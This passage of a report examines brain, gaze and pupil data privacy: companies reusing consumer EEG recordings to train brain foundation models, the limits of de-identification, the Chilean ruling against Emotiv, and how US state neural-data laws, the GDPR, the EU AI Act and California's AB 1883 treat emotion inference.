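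Companies can also use stored recordings to train models for use on other people. Ordinary classifiers need labelled recordings, which are scarce, but developers can begin training a "brain foundation model" on unlabelled ones. In one common method, software hides parts of each recording and the model learns to fill them in. Developers then adapt the model to a particular task with a much smaller set of labelled recordings. A sleep recording with no emotion labels can therefore help train a model that infers other people's emotions.

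### From the headset to a third party

Suppose a nurse called Ines sleeps for eight hours in a headband with four electrodes. If each electrode takes 256 readings a second, the raw signal contains about 29 million voltage readings. The headband only needs to keep them until her phone has received them, so they are easy to delete at this point.

The app on Ines's phone also collects personal details about her. According to Neurosity's *Privacy Policy*, for example, the company's emotion-tracking app asks for the user's region, gender, handedness and year of birth, and the company stores both sensor data and processed data. If Ines removed an app like this, she would delete at most the copy on her phone.

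Many consumer devices then send the data to cloud servers for analysis, according to the Centre for Future Generations. For each half-minute of Ines's night, software there might calculate the signal's power in five frequency bands at each electrode. That makes 19,200 features, from which a classifier produces 960 labels such as "deep sleep". It could also add labels for mood. LaCasse's *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues* describes a study of 16 neurotechnology firms, which generally treat such "inferred data" as a separate category. Full deletion would have to include the raw signal, the features, the labels and any backups. Failing to delete the labels could hurt Ines most, because a line such as "anxious on 12 of 30 nights" is much easier to understand and pass on than millions of voltages.

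If the company uses the recording of Ines's night for training, it copies the recording into a training set, perhaps with a code in place of her name. It can then delete that copy only if it still knows which code is hers. Removing her influence from the trained model is harder. Training adjusts a very large number of values in the model, and each adjustment builds on the earlier ones, so no separate part of the finished model contains her influence. The surest way to remove it is to train the model again without her recording.

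Even so, she should probably worry more about her recording than about the model. Her eight hours, among tens of thousands, will barely change what the model learns, but the company can run the finished model on her recording for as long as it keeps the file.

The last step is transfer to a third party, such as a research partner, a contractor or a firm that buys the company. The third party may receive the raw signal, the features, the labels or the model, and make its own copies. The company can tell a partner to delete everything, but has little means of checking that the partner has done so.

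### Sleep recordings as training data

In November 2026, *Science* magazine published an investigation of this kind of re-use, done with the Pulitzer Center's AI Accountability Network. According to Tom's Hardware's *Wearable sleep trackers are using your brainwaves to train AI models*, the journalists found that consumer companies had collected tens of millions of hours of EEG. Several were using it to develop brain foundation models, which their privacy policies had not initially spelled out.

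One of them was Interaxon, the Canadian maker of the Muse headband for sleep and meditation. Bradbury (2026), in *Muse sleep band users weren't told their brain data was training AI*, reports that the company removed names and email addresses from about 50,000 hours of users' EEG, then trained a model on the data without explicitly telling them. When *Science* asked, Interaxon's chief marketing officer, Nadia Kumentas, agreed that users should be explicitly informed. The company then disclosed in its privacy policy that it trains models on de-identified data.

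Interaxon had disclosed the model publicly. In a June 2025 press release, Muse advertised a "Foundational Brain Model" and a collection of over 1 billion minutes of EEG from more than 16 million sessions. That is nearly 17 million hours, so 50,000 hours would be about 0.3% of it. But someone who buys a headband to sleep better has no reason to follow the company's press releases, and would reasonably expect to find this information in the privacy policy.

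The case is evidence of undisclosed re-use, but not that anyone used the model against a customer. Tech Times UK's *Muse Users' Brain Data Was Used To Train AI* (2026) adds that the investigation did not establish whether Interaxon's model can detect seizures, as models of this type may learn to do.

*同意看睡眠報告不等於授權腦波 穿戴裝置蒐集數千萬小時隱私訓練AI* (許, 2026) reports that Emotiv, an American maker of EEG headsets, had trained a "Large Brain model" on recordings from users of its high-end devices. In response to the investigation, Emotiv changed its policy to train models on de-identified neural data only if users opt in. This protects people better than disclosure alone, because users who never read the policy stay out of the training set. Neither company's new wording changes models it has already trained, and Bradbury notes that removing the data's influence afterwards is extremely difficult.

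Companies can also get training data by recruiting people to be recorded. Tom's Hardware's *Basement AI lab captures 10,000 hours of brain scans* describes Conduit, a San Francisco start-up that wants to turn thoughts into text. It recorded roughly 10,000 hours from thousands of people in a basement studio. People who visit a studio like this at least know they are there to be recorded. But Conduit spent six months collecting a fifth as much data as Interaxon took from its existing recordings, so it is easy to see why companies would be tempted to re-use customers' data.

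### What companies promise

The Neurorights Foundation, which campaigns to protect brain data, had found similar problems two years earlier. Its report, *Safeguarding Brain Data* (Genser, Damianos and Yuste, 2024), examined the privacy policies and user agreements of 30 companies that sold neurotechnology to consumers. The *Science* investigation reviewed 57 companies, and the figures from it below are taken from Bradbury's account.

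| Policy | 2024 review (30 companies) | 2026 investigation (57 companies) |
|---|---|---|
| Rules out selling users' data | 4 (13%) | 6 (11%) |
| Allows data to pass to a new owner | 12 (40%) | More than two-thirds |
| Covers only the website, or does not exist | 8 (27%) | 15 (26%) |

The two groups of companies differ, so the second row does not prove that policies have become more permissive. The row still matters to anyone who chose a headset because they trusted its maker, since the recordings could end up with a buyer who has very different plans for them.

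In 2024, only 14 of the 30 companies explicitly let users delete data, and some offered this right only in certain places, such as the European Union. Only 13 mentioned neural data, which leaves many customers unsure whether a right to delete "personal data" covers their brain recordings. Seventeen mentioned removing identifying details, but none explained how difficult this is with neural data.

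Genser and colleagues count unclear policies as permission in some of their review's most striking figures. They conclude that 29 companies can pass data to third parties, but only 20 had policies that allowed it, and the other nine were unclear. Only two companies implied that they sold data. A vague policy is not evidence that a company shares data, though a customer deciding whether to buy a headset would be wise to assume that it does. The review could also understate what companies do, because it covered only their documents, which may leave things out, as Interaxon's did.

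### Chile's ruling against Emotiv

In August 2023, Chile's Supreme Court became the first court to find that a consumer neurotechnology company had failed to protect someone's brain data. The data came from Guido Girardi, a physician and former senator who had bought a wireless EEG headset from Emotiv. *Govern neurodata by how it’s used, not where it’s from* (The Transmitter, 2026) describes the case. Its writer, José Muñoz, contributed to a brief supporting Girardi.

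Girardi had chosen Emotiv's free licence, so he could not access his own recordings without paying for a "Pro" licence. Recordings made under the free licence stayed in the company's cloud, even after a user deleted the account. The privacy policy Girardi accepted allowed Emotiv to keep his data and share it with third parties for purposes he had never specifically approved.

The court found that Emotiv had violated Girardi's constitutional right to mental integrity, according to Open Forum's *Your brain for sale*. It held that using the data for scientific research required express consent, and that information collected for one purpose "cannot be used differently without its owner's knowledge and approval". It ordered Emotiv to delete Girardi's data immediately. It also banned sales of its Insight headset in Chile until the company revised its privacy policies, though Emotiv could still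 sell the headset elsewhere.

In *A Collaborative Approach to Neurotech Regulation*, Emotiv states that it has invested since its founding in de-identifying all EEG data and protecting it with encryption and other safeguards. This is a serious defence of its general approach, because if nobody could connect a recording with Girardi, research on it would seem unlikely to harm him and might benefit patients.

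De-identifying recordings conflicts with deleting them on request. A company that has destroyed every link between a recording and its owner cannot find the recording when the owner wants it deleted, but as long as the company keeps a link, the recording is not anonymous. Emotiv could carry out the court's order only if it could tell which recordings were Girardi's.

A copy of Emotiv's *Privacy Policy* from July 2025, almost two years after the ruling, listed EEG as a type of "non-identifiable information", separate from personal information. A user who read this could easily conclude that a right to delete personal information did not cover the EEG.

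### Why removing names may not anonymise a recording

Whether EEG data is "non-identifiable" depends on what other data the holder has. The voltages alone don't reveal whose they are, but someone who also has a named recording of the same person, for example from a hospital or another headset maker, can look for a match.

Tech Times UK cites a 2018 experiment at Korea University in which software identified people from EEG recorded at rest. It was right 88.4% of the time among 17 participants, compared with about 6% for guessing. Gkintoni and Halkiopoulos report accuracies of 85% to 98% for identifying people with machine learning. The network described earlier, tested on 40 people, was less accurate.

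A high score can exaggerate the danger if both recordings come from one sitting. The electrodes have not moved and the person is about equally tired in both, so the software may partly be matching the session rather than the person. A real search would compare recordings made months apart, perhaps with different headsets. Accuracy should then be lower, but single-session tests cannot show by how much. Results from clinical equipment also may not apply to headbands, because headbands have fewer electrodes and, according to Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People’s Privacy?*, manufacturers design them to look good or go unnoticed, which somewhat reduces the quality of the recording.

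The number of candidates matters just as much. Suppose a program recognises the right person 95% of the time and wrongly matches any other person 1% of the time (both figures are invented). If someone uses it to search for Ines among 20,000 users in her region, it will wrongly match about 200 people, so fewer than 1 in 200 matches will be correct.

Ordinary details can shrink that crowd. If half of the users are women, one in ten is left-handed and their birth years are spread evenly over 60 years, only about 17 of them will be left-handed women born in the same year as Ines. Searching within this group gives an average of 0.16 false matches:

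share of matches that are correct ≈ 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.16) ≈ 86%

If the program recognised her only half the time after a change of headset, a match would still be correct about 76% of the time. An identification method that is nearly useless on its own can therefore become dangerous when a company stores age, gender and handedness with the EEG. Some companies collect much more. Scientific American reports that Entertech, a Chinese company, has accumulated millions of raw EEG recordings along with personal information, and that its policy also covers GPS signals and the websites people visit. A record of where someone sleeps can identify her without any analysis of the EEG.

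Gaze recordings have the same weakness. Researchers have told people apart by how fast their eyes jump and how long they rest on each point. Software that does this well with laboratory data may do much worse with a webcam, because a jump often lasts less than a twentieth of a second. A webcam taking 30 pictures a second catches one or two images of it, while a laboratory tracker taking 1,000 readings a second catches dozens of readings. But gaze also reveals what someone looked at. A nameless record of a person's eyes moving over dating profiles could show which gender the person was browsing and, combined with the app's log, whose profiles they were.

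### The case for keeping recordings

If companies and laboratories deleted recordings as soon as they had used them, they would lose some benefits. According to 許, Piramidal, a start-up working with the Cleveland Clinic, used more than 4 million hours of EEG to develop a seizure detector that found 90% of seizures in early research. Doctors would also need to know its false-alarm rate. Still, nobody could collect that much data from scratch for every new medical idea.

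Consumer headbands can reach far more people than a laboratory can. A study described by ScienceBlog used Muse headbands to test 6,000 people. One of the researchers said a laboratory could manage perhaps three people on a good day, a rate at which 6,000 would take 2,000 days. People also use the headbands during everyday activities outside traditional laboratories, according to Interaxon employees in a talk description published by Microsoft. A model trained on such data is more likely to work at home.

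The strongest reason to share data may be that other researchers can find mistakes. Khan and colleagues, and later Xu and Plataniotis, could expose inflated scores largely because the teams behind DEAP, SEED and FACED had kept and shared their recordings. Without those collections, accuracies above 90% would have been far harder to challenge, and companies could have gone on quoting them to sell devices.

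None of these benefits requires companies to hide what they do with people's signals. Muse users in the ScienceBlog account could choose to share their EEG for research, so Interaxon already knew how to ask. Some people will refuse, and those who agree may be younger, healthier or more trusting than the rest, which could make a model less accurate for everyone else. That is a reason for companies to recruit more widely and explain the research better, but it doesn't give them the right to include people who would have refused.

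### Technical protections and limits on use

Processing data on the headset or phone gives the broadest technical protection. Ines's phone could work out her sleep stages, show her the result and never upload the raw signal. The company could not then train a model on her recording, lose it to hackers or pass it to a buyer. But the software would have to be small enough to run on a phone, and the company would have more trouble finding and fixing errors. Ines would also have to trust the company not to release an update that uploads the signal or adds a mood classifier. Local processing also does not protect her from a jealous partner who can unlock her phone.

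Keeping only features prevents later analyses that need the full signal. In Ines's case, it would replace 29 million readings with 19,200 numbers. A doctor could no longer check whether a strange result came from a loose electrode, and researchers could not search the night's data for early signs of a disease that the features don't capture. But the features can still be revealing. Yuan, He and Liu tried to infer attraction from this kind of data. Bradbury also cites research this year at the University of South-Eastern Norway, which found that features derived from EEG can contain sensitive information specific to a patient. Keeping only the 960 sleep labels would protect Ines much better, but they are enough only if nobody needs more than a sleep report.

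If a company deletes raw recordings after 30 days, better software invented in 2030 can't be used to analyse recordings from 2026. But users can't re-examine old nights either, and a patient who later develops Parkinson's loses an early record that might have helped to explain the illness. A company could let users choose longer storage for this reason. The 30-day limit also has to cover backups and partners' copies, and it doesn't undo any training the company did with the recordings before deleting them.

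Adding random noise to gaze or pupil data can hide the small differences that identify a person or suggest a preference, while leaving larger movements usable. But enough noise to hide someone's habits may also make it impossible to select small letters on a screen by eye, a serious loss for a paralysed patient.

Noise can also wear off. In the dating-app experiment described earlier, pupils widened by only 0.04 millimetres more for the most liked faces than for the least liked. Suppose that a phone adds separate random errors of about 0.5 millimetres to every pupil reading. One reading then reveals almost nothing about such a difference. But when someone averages *n* readings, independent errors shrink by the square root of *n*:

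remaining error = 0.5 / √2,500 = 0.01 millimetres

A tracker that takes 60 readings a second collects 2,500 in about 42 seconds. Averaging that many readings would cancel most of the added noise, although changes in light would still distort the result. A system that relies on noise for privacy must therefore also limit how many readings it releases about one person, or add errors that do not average out.

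Limits on purpose instead let a company hold data but restrict what it may do with them. Muñoz argues in The Transmitter for rules based on use, which he thinks would protect people without freezing basic research. Under such a rule, a laboratory could keep Ines's recording to study sleep, but an employer could not use it to judge her mood. Companies would have to ask people again before using their data for a new purpose, which takes time and loses some participants.

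A purpose limit does little unless it is specific. "Improving our services" could cover almost anything, including a move from sleep into dating. ZME Science reports that companies already market some neurotechnology as a way to improve swiping on dating apps. Someone also has to check that companies keep to the limit, since users cannot see what happens on their servers. Mathews (2025) notes in *Neurotech Laws and Legislation Update* that some American states regulate neural data and list purpose limitation among companies' duties. But almost none of the 16 firms in LaCasse's account reported any contact with data protection authorities, and Interaxon changed its policy only after journalists asked.

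## What the law covers and what it misses

Legal protection varies because some laws depend on where the data came from, some on what the data reveal, and some on what people do with them. In France, an employer may not use smartwatches to identify unhappy staff, but a shop may, within limits, use cameras to identify unhappy customers. Connecticut gives special protection to recordings of brain activity but not to recordings of pupils.

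### Laws about the source of the data

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, which can include how a company collects, uses or shares neural data, according to Antonopoulos in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*. But the FTC cannot regulate medical devices directly, and it has to show case by case that a practice was unfair or deceptive. A company that discloses in its privacy policy that it infers users' moods would be hard to accuse of deception.

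Several states have added neural data to the kinds of information their privacy laws protect. Colorado did so first, in April 2024. The table compares its law with three that followed.

| State | Nerves outside the brain and spinal cord | Other limits on the definition | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado (2024) | Covered | Only data used, or meant to be used, for identification | Get consent first |
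| California (2024) | Covered | Excludes information inferred from nonneural information | Let people limit certain uses |
| Montana (2025) | Covered | Excludes physical effects such as pupil dilation, movement and breathing rate | Get express consent |
| Connecticut (2025) | Not covered | None comparable | Get consent first |

All four definitions can include EEG, which records brain activity directly. Pupil and skin recordings may not be covered, even by a law that includes the peripheral nervous system (the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord). Some of these nerves widen the pupils and drive the sweat glands, but a camera measures the size of the pupil and a skin sensor measures sweat, so neither records nerve activity itself. Montana's law explicitly excludes pupil dilation. In California, a company could argue that it had inferred nerve activity from nonneural information, although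 this argument is weaker for skin conductance because the sweat glands of the palms respond so closely to nerve signals. Covering peripheral nerves makes a clearer difference for devices such as wristbands that pick up the electrical signals sent to the hand.

A headset company that uses EEG to infer moods, but never to identify anyone, seems to fall outside Colorado's definition, even though the inference may be what its customers would object to.

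Daniel Solove, an American law professor, considers many of the state definitions too narrow because they leave out the peripheral nervous system (Solove (2026), in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*). He also thinks widening them would not be enough, since companies can learn a great deal about people's minds from data unrelated to the nervous system.

### Laws about what the data reveal

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to any information about an identifiable person. It gives extra protection to "special categories", which include data about health, sex life and sexual orientation. Companies may not process these unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent.

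Emotions are not on the list. A record that Ines, the nurse with the sleep headband, felt sad on Tuesday is ordinary personal data, but a record suggesting she has depression is health data. Biometric data, meaning measurements of a person's body or behaviour, are on the list only if someone uses them to identify a person uniquely.

Personal data outside the GDPR's special categories still have some protection. In 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority ruled on Budapest Bank's use of AI to analyse the emotions of customers and employees from their voices. It did not classify the recordings as special-category data, but it found several breaches of the GDPR and ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*. The authority also called for a separate assessment of the effect on employees, because they depend on their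 employer and are easier to pressure.

The EU court widened the special categories in August 2022, in case C-184/20. Lithuanian law required the head of a publicly funded organisation to declare his private interests, and an ethics commission published such declarations online, which could include the name of a spouse or partner. Readers could easily work out that a man who named a male partner was gay or bisexual, even if he hadn't said so. The court ruled that information belongs in the special categories if someone could deduce a person's sexual orientation from it.

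The ruling matters for gaze and pupil recordings because they could reveal which gender a person is attracted to, even without an explicit label. In a 2023 case against Meta, the court added that the protection applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. The rule therefore also protects a heterosexual man whom a classifier wrongly labels gay.

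It is less clear when a raw recording counts as revealing sexual orientation. If the Zurich network were applied to resting EEG from the general population, most of its "gay" labels would be wrong. If even a classifier this weak is enough, every EEG recording might count as data about sexual orientation. If it is not, a company could store the recordings under the ordinary rules until someone built a better classifier.

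Solove describes this difficulty in a second essay, *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law* (2026). In his main example, the American retailer Target inferred that customers were pregnant from purchases such as unscented lotion and cotton balls. The customers knew that Target had a record of their shopping, but not that it was learning about their health. Solove thinks such inferences defeat laws based on notice and consent, because people cannot evaluate what they are giving away. They also defeat laws that list types of sensitive data, because almost any data can become sensitive when a company combines it with other data.

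The EU court's reading has no obvious stopping point. A video call could reveal a person's pulse and perhaps something about their desires, but treating every video call as data about sexual orientation would be absurd. This objection is weaker once a company has made the inference. A file that contains the label "attracted to men" is plainly sensitive, and a regulator can act on it without working out everything that other data might reveal.

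### Emotion inference at work and school

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems mainly by their use. Its bans have applied since 2 February 2025. A company that breaks one can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, but list EEG, eye tracking, heartbeats and electrocardiograms among the possible sources. The ban therefore applies whether an employer infers emotions from camera footage or from heartbeats recorded by a wristband.

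"Workplace" includes vehicles, shops and video meetings, and the ban protects trainees, volunteers and job applicants as well as employees. A call centre may track anger in its customers but not in its staff. An adult may choose to use a language app that infers emotions, but a school may not require its pupils to use one.

The ban covers inferring emotions, but not detecting physical states. Noting that a newsreader smiled does not count as emotion recognition unless the system also concludes that she was happy. Pain and fatigue do not count as emotions, so a drowsiness alarm in a lorry falls outside the ban. An employer would find it harder to defend a system that claims to measure only activation, because the European Commission gives "emotional arousal" and anxiety as examples of emotions that a school may not detect during an online exam. The Commission also says schools may not infer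 students' interest and attention.

The Commission reads both exceptions narrowly. Therapeutic systems must be approved medical devices, and general monitoring of stress or burnout does not qualify. The safety exception is for protecting life and health, so employers cannot use it to look for thieves. Employers may sometimes measure stress in people who work with dangerous machines or chemicals, but they may not use the readings to judge those workers' performance.

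In Prégent's thought experiment, Marie's hospital could argue that a distressed surgeon endangers patients. But it would have to show that no less intrusive check would be enough, which would be difficult because it could instead test her attention or how steady her hands are.

The ban has no exception for workers who agree. This protects people who feel unable to refuse, but it may also frustrate an employee who wants her employer's watch to help her manage stress. The guidelines allow emotion recognition for personal training if the results never reach the human resources department and do not affect the person's job. This is a sensible compromise, but the Act itself contains no such exception. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledge that the Commission's guidelines are not binding and that only the EU court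 can interpret the Act with authority.

Other parts of the ban are uncertain too. The Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, points out that the Act does not distinguish moods from emotions. It is unclear how the ban applies to software whose main purpose is something else, such as a program that transcribes meetings and also reports how people felt. The article mentions only emotions, while the Commission's guidelines also include intentions, such as an employee's plan to resign.

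A larger doubt is what "biometric data" means. The AI Act's definition does not require that the data can identify someone, but one of the Act's introductory paragraphs says the term should be interpreted in light of the GDPR, whose definition does. If the court followed the GDPR, an employer might argue that a simple pulse sensor cannot identify anyone and so falls outside the ban. The Commission's wider reading makes more sense. An employer who issues the watches already knows who is wearing each one, so a stress score can harm a worker even if her pulse alone could not identify her.

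### Sexual orientation and predictions of crime

The AI Act also bans systems that use biometric data to categorise individual people by their sex life or sexual orientation, or by characteristics such as race or religion. A company may not sell a headset in the EU that labels its wearer gay or heterosexual, even if the wearer consents and the label is accurate. The ban is much broader than the asylum rulings, which concern what officials may accept as evidence.

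The Act does not apply to AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research, so researchers in an EU country could still repeat the Zurich experiment. That is close to what Olbrich wanted, but anyone who turned the trained network into a product or a police test would lose the exemption.

The ban excludes the "categorising of biometric data in the area of law enforcement", which could be read as allowing police to test suspects' sexual orientation. The European Commission gives much narrower examples, such as sorting images of child abuse by hair colour or scars to help identify victims. It also refers to a separate EU directive forbidding police profiling that leads to discrimination based on sexual orientation. The examples and the directive make the broad reading hard to defend, but clearer wording in the Act would have been better.

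Unlike the ban on emotion inference at work, the ban on categorisation has no medical exception. The Act does not settle whether sexual interest in children is part of a man's "sex life or sexual orientation". If a court decided that it was, clinics in the EU could not use the German eye-tracking classifier outside research, even to help treat him.

The Act separately bans using an AI system to predict whether a person will commit an offence solely from a profile of that person or an assessment of their personality traits. The German regulator gives the example of police who predict riots or terrorism from biometric data such as facial features, without a human assessment based on verifiable facts (Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*). By the same reasoning, police could not use an eye-tracking result alone to put a man with no known offence on a list of likely abusers.

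The word "solely" leaves room for legitimate assessments. EU law already requires an assessment of reoffending risk for people convicted of sexual offences against children. A psychiatrist who considers a man's convictions, behaviour and treatment alongside an eye-tracking score is not relying on the score alone. But the European Commission warns that the other information must be "real, substantial and meaningful", so police could not get around the ban by adding a man's address to his score.

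When the law permits an AI system to assess someone's risk of offending, the system is still "high-risk". The duties for that category also apply to most emotion recognition systems.

### Emotion recognition outside work and school

Emotion recognition is generally legal in shops, dating apps and homes, but it counts as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (May 2026) confirm the high-risk classification for systems outside workplaces and schools, and for systems inside them that meet the medical or safety exception.

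Providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, check their training data, document how the system works and allow for human oversight. They will also have to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and state it, but the Act sets no minimum. For emotion recognition, the method of testing therefore matters as much as the score, since a company could truthfully report 97% accuracy from a test on film clips that were also used to train the system.

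These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the 2026 Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, delayed them until 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, including emotion recognition. For high-risk AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws, they now begin on 2 August 2028. William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems* describes the delay as defensible because technical standards and the bodies that check compliance were not ready. Until the duties apply, a dating app could infer emotions without meeting the AI Act's accuracy requirements, although the GDPR would still apply.

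One duty that did begin on schedule, on 2 August 2026, requires organisations that use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation to tell the people exposed to it, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) page confirms. They must do so no later than the first exposure. For example, a games company might show a message before play begins, or a museum might put a sign at each entrance.

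The notice required by the AI Act can be very short. Organisations must tell people that the system is operating but not why, although the GDPR requires them to explain their purposes. Police may use permitted systems without telling people, subject to safeguards. The European Commission (2026) states that giving notice does not make a system lawful, so a shop cannot justify a forbidden use by putting up a sign.

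The duty also does not cover private use, because someone who uses an AI system for personal, non-professional purposes is not a "deployer" under the Act. Alfred, who wore emotion-tracking glasses to dinner in Prégent's example, would not have to warn his friends. This exemption is reasonable for a private stress diary, but less so for glasses that infer the feelings of everyone at the table.

### California's AB 1883

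California's ban on emotion inference at work, AB 1883, became law on 30 September 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), an employer may not use an AI surveillance tool on employees to recognise, infer or predict anyone's emotional state, or to collect neural data. The law covers private companies and public bodies, including cities and state universities.

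California's law defines neural data as information generated by measuring an employee's central or peripheral nervous system, excluding information inferred from nonneural sources. This exclusion matters less than it does in the state's general privacy law, because the ban on emotion inference applies to any source. An employer who infers sadness from a watch, a camera or a worker's emails could break the law even if none of these produces neural data. The EU ban is narrower in this respect because it covers only inferences from biometric data. But California's law protects only current employees, while the EU ban also protects job applicants.

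The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee said an earlier version of the bill targeted "particularly invasive and scientifically questionable practices". That version would also have restricted inferences about how workers walk and whether they were taking part in legally protected activities.

The safety exception is hard to interpret. Under the final text, the ban does not stop an employer from using a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of a banned tool. An employer could read this as permission to infer emotions whenever the aim is safety. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg reads it more narrowly, as permission to use safety tools that do not infer emotions or collect neural data.

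The earlier version supports the law firm's reading of what lawmakers intended, because it allowed safety tools only if they did not use AI to infer emotional states. But the final text omits that condition, and a court might conclude that lawmakers removed it on purpose. If so, a warehouse could monitor stress as long as it said the purpose was to prevent accidents. A narrow exception like the EU's would have avoided much of this uncertainty.

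A separate exemption covers work on aircraft and on products or services for defence, space or national security. It applies only where an employer reasonably needs the tool to comply with a federal law, regulation or binding contract.

The penalty is up to $500 per violation, so its effect depends on how courts count violations. Suppose a company monitors 200 workers on 250 days a year. The maximum penalty for that year would be $25 million if courts counted one violation per worker per day, $100,000 if they counted one per worker, and $500, a negligible sum for most large companies, if they counted the whole programme as one violation.

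The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, and in court they can seek punitive damages, legal fees and an order to stop the monitoring. According to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*, the state Senate removed workers' right to sue their employers. The final text still refers to an employee recovering a penalty, but it gives only the commissioner and prosecutors express power to bring a case. A worker who discovers that her employer is tracking her moods through her watch may therefore have to persuade an official to act.

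### Four cases

The table applies these laws to four uses. The state-law column covers the four American neural-data laws described above, and "probably" marks places where a law's wording is open to dispute.

| Case | State neural-data laws | GDPR | EU AI Act | AB 1883 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An EEG headset infers its owner's mood at home | Covered, but in Colorado only if the data serve to identify people | Covered, with stricter rules if the data reveal illness or orientation | Legal, with high-risk duties from December 2027 | Does not apply |
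| A phone camera reads pupils in a dating app | Probably not covered | Covered, and explicit consent is probably necessary | Legal for emotions with notice, but banned for sorting users by orientation | Does not apply |
| An employer infers stress from workers' watches | Probably not covered | Covered, and workers' consent is rarely valid | Banned, with narrow medical and safety exceptions | Banned from 2027, with a disputed safety exception |
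| A VR headset uses gaze to choose advertisements | Probably not covered | Covered, with stricter rules if gaze reveals orientation or health | Legal for emotions with notice, but banned for sorting users by orientation | Does not apply |

The EEG headset is the only one of the four that the neural-data laws clearly cover. In the EU, its classification also depends on what the software infers. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system that infers patients' health from EEG would be high-risk as biometric categorisation (Osborne Clarke, *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health*, 2026). One that infers sadness is high-risk as emotion recognition. If the maker changed the inference from "sadness" to "depression", the headset would probably stay high-risk and might also need approval as a medical device.

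The dating app is the hardest case. Suppose it predicts which profiles each user will like, without labelling anyone gay or heterosexual. If it predicts that a man will like only men, anyone who reads the predictions can guess his orientation. The GDPR, as interpreted in the 2022 ruling, treats such predictions as sensitive data. The AI Act may not ban the system, because the European Commission says the ban covers systems whose "objective" is to infer a listed characteristic. The company could answer that its objective is to find good matches, and that users have already told it which genders they want to see.

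That answer is reasonable if the app uses only the preferences people stated. It fails if the app detects that a married man who asked to see women responds more strongly to men, and then changes what it shows him. The company would have inferred something he had not told it, and anyone who glanced at his phone might learn it too. The company may also argue that attraction is not an emotion, since the AI Act's list of examples does not include it, but the list is not complete and the Commission interprets "emotions" broadly.

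The law can treat the same smartwatch differently depending on its purpose. According to heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms*, the draft guidelines classify AI that detects feelings from heart rate in a smartwatch as high-risk. A runner may still buy such a watch and use it freely, but if her employer supplies it to track her stress, the system is banned.

A VR headset can track a person's eyes for hours, and an advertiser might infer excitement from this data to time an offer. The Act generally allows this, although it separately bans certain forms of harmful manipulation and exploitation. A system that only estimates age or gender is not high-risk, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells, but the organisation using it must still tell the wearer. A headset that chose advertisements based on the wearer's inferred sexual orientation would be illegal. The European Commission gives a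 similar example of a social media platform that infers users' orientation from their photographs and uses it to target advertisements.

### Should the law follow the source, the inference or the use?

Supporters of special rights for the brain, or "neurorights", think existing privacy law does not protect people's minds well enough. In *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology*, Ienca and Andorno (2017) proposed rights to cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity (a person's sense of remaining the same person). Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information derived from it, and its Supreme Court ruled against Emotiv in 2023.

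The best argument for this approach is that nobody knows what a brain recording will reveal in ten years. A company knows when it is recording EEG, so it can follow a rule about the source of the data before anyone has found a way to draw harmful inferences from it. A constitutional right is also harder for a future government to remove than an ordinary privacy rule.

The legal scholar Jan Christoph Bublitz (2022), in *Novel neurorights*, criticises proposals of this kind for treating the brain as too exceptional and neglecting existing rights. The four cases give his criticism some support. A law about brain recordings does not protect a worker whose employer infers the same distress from her pulse, or a man whose phone infers attraction from his pupils. It may also burden harmless research. A laboratory studying how people hear rhythms would have to follow the strict rules, while an advertiser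 inferring moods from eye movements would not.

For this reason, Solove wants lawmakers to rethink how they regulate the collection and use of personal data in general, while Muñoz, in The Transmitter, favours the use-based rules described earlier. Both approaches would stop a company from avoiding the law by choosing a different sensor.

Rules about how recordings are used work only if someone enforces them, and a state that imprisons gay people will not enforce a ban on using recordings to look for them. A recording that a company collected for sleep tracking or entertainment could still exist after a hostile government comes to power. Limits on collecting and keeping recordings would protect people better in that situation, because the police could not obtain recordings that were never made or had already been deleted.

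Rules about inferences cover every sensor, including future ones, and apply before an employer or official acts on the result. But regulators must decide how strongly a recording must be linked to a trait before the rules apply. One workable approach would be to treat a recording as sensitive when a company tries to infer a sensitive trait from it, stores a label for that trait or gives the recording to someone likely to make the inference. Most video calls would then not count as sensitive, but a company could still keep risky recordings by claiming that it had no plans for them.

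These approaches can also work together, as they already do in the EU, where the GDPR limits the use of data that reveal sexual orientation and the AI Act bans systems designed to infer it. India's *Selvi* ruling adds a rule against compulsion, which protects suspects whatever test investigators want to use. The main drawback of combining rules is complexity. A small company that makes a meditation headband may have to deal with several definitions of neural data in America and two of biometric data in Europe.

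### International standards and advice

The laws and court rulings above are binding, but most international standards on neurotechnology are not. In November 2025 the member states of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted a *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology*. It advises against using neurotechnology on children for anything other than treatment, and warns against using it to monitor workers' productivity or build profiles of them. Governments can model their own laws on it, but a worker cannot sue an employer for ignoring it.

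The October 2026 paper on neural data from the OECD, which advises mostly wealthy countries on policy, is not binding either, but such a paper can help their governments agree on terms. This would be useful because the companies the OECD studied commonly separate inferred data from the recordings themselves, while Connecticut's definition of neural data depends on what the device measured.

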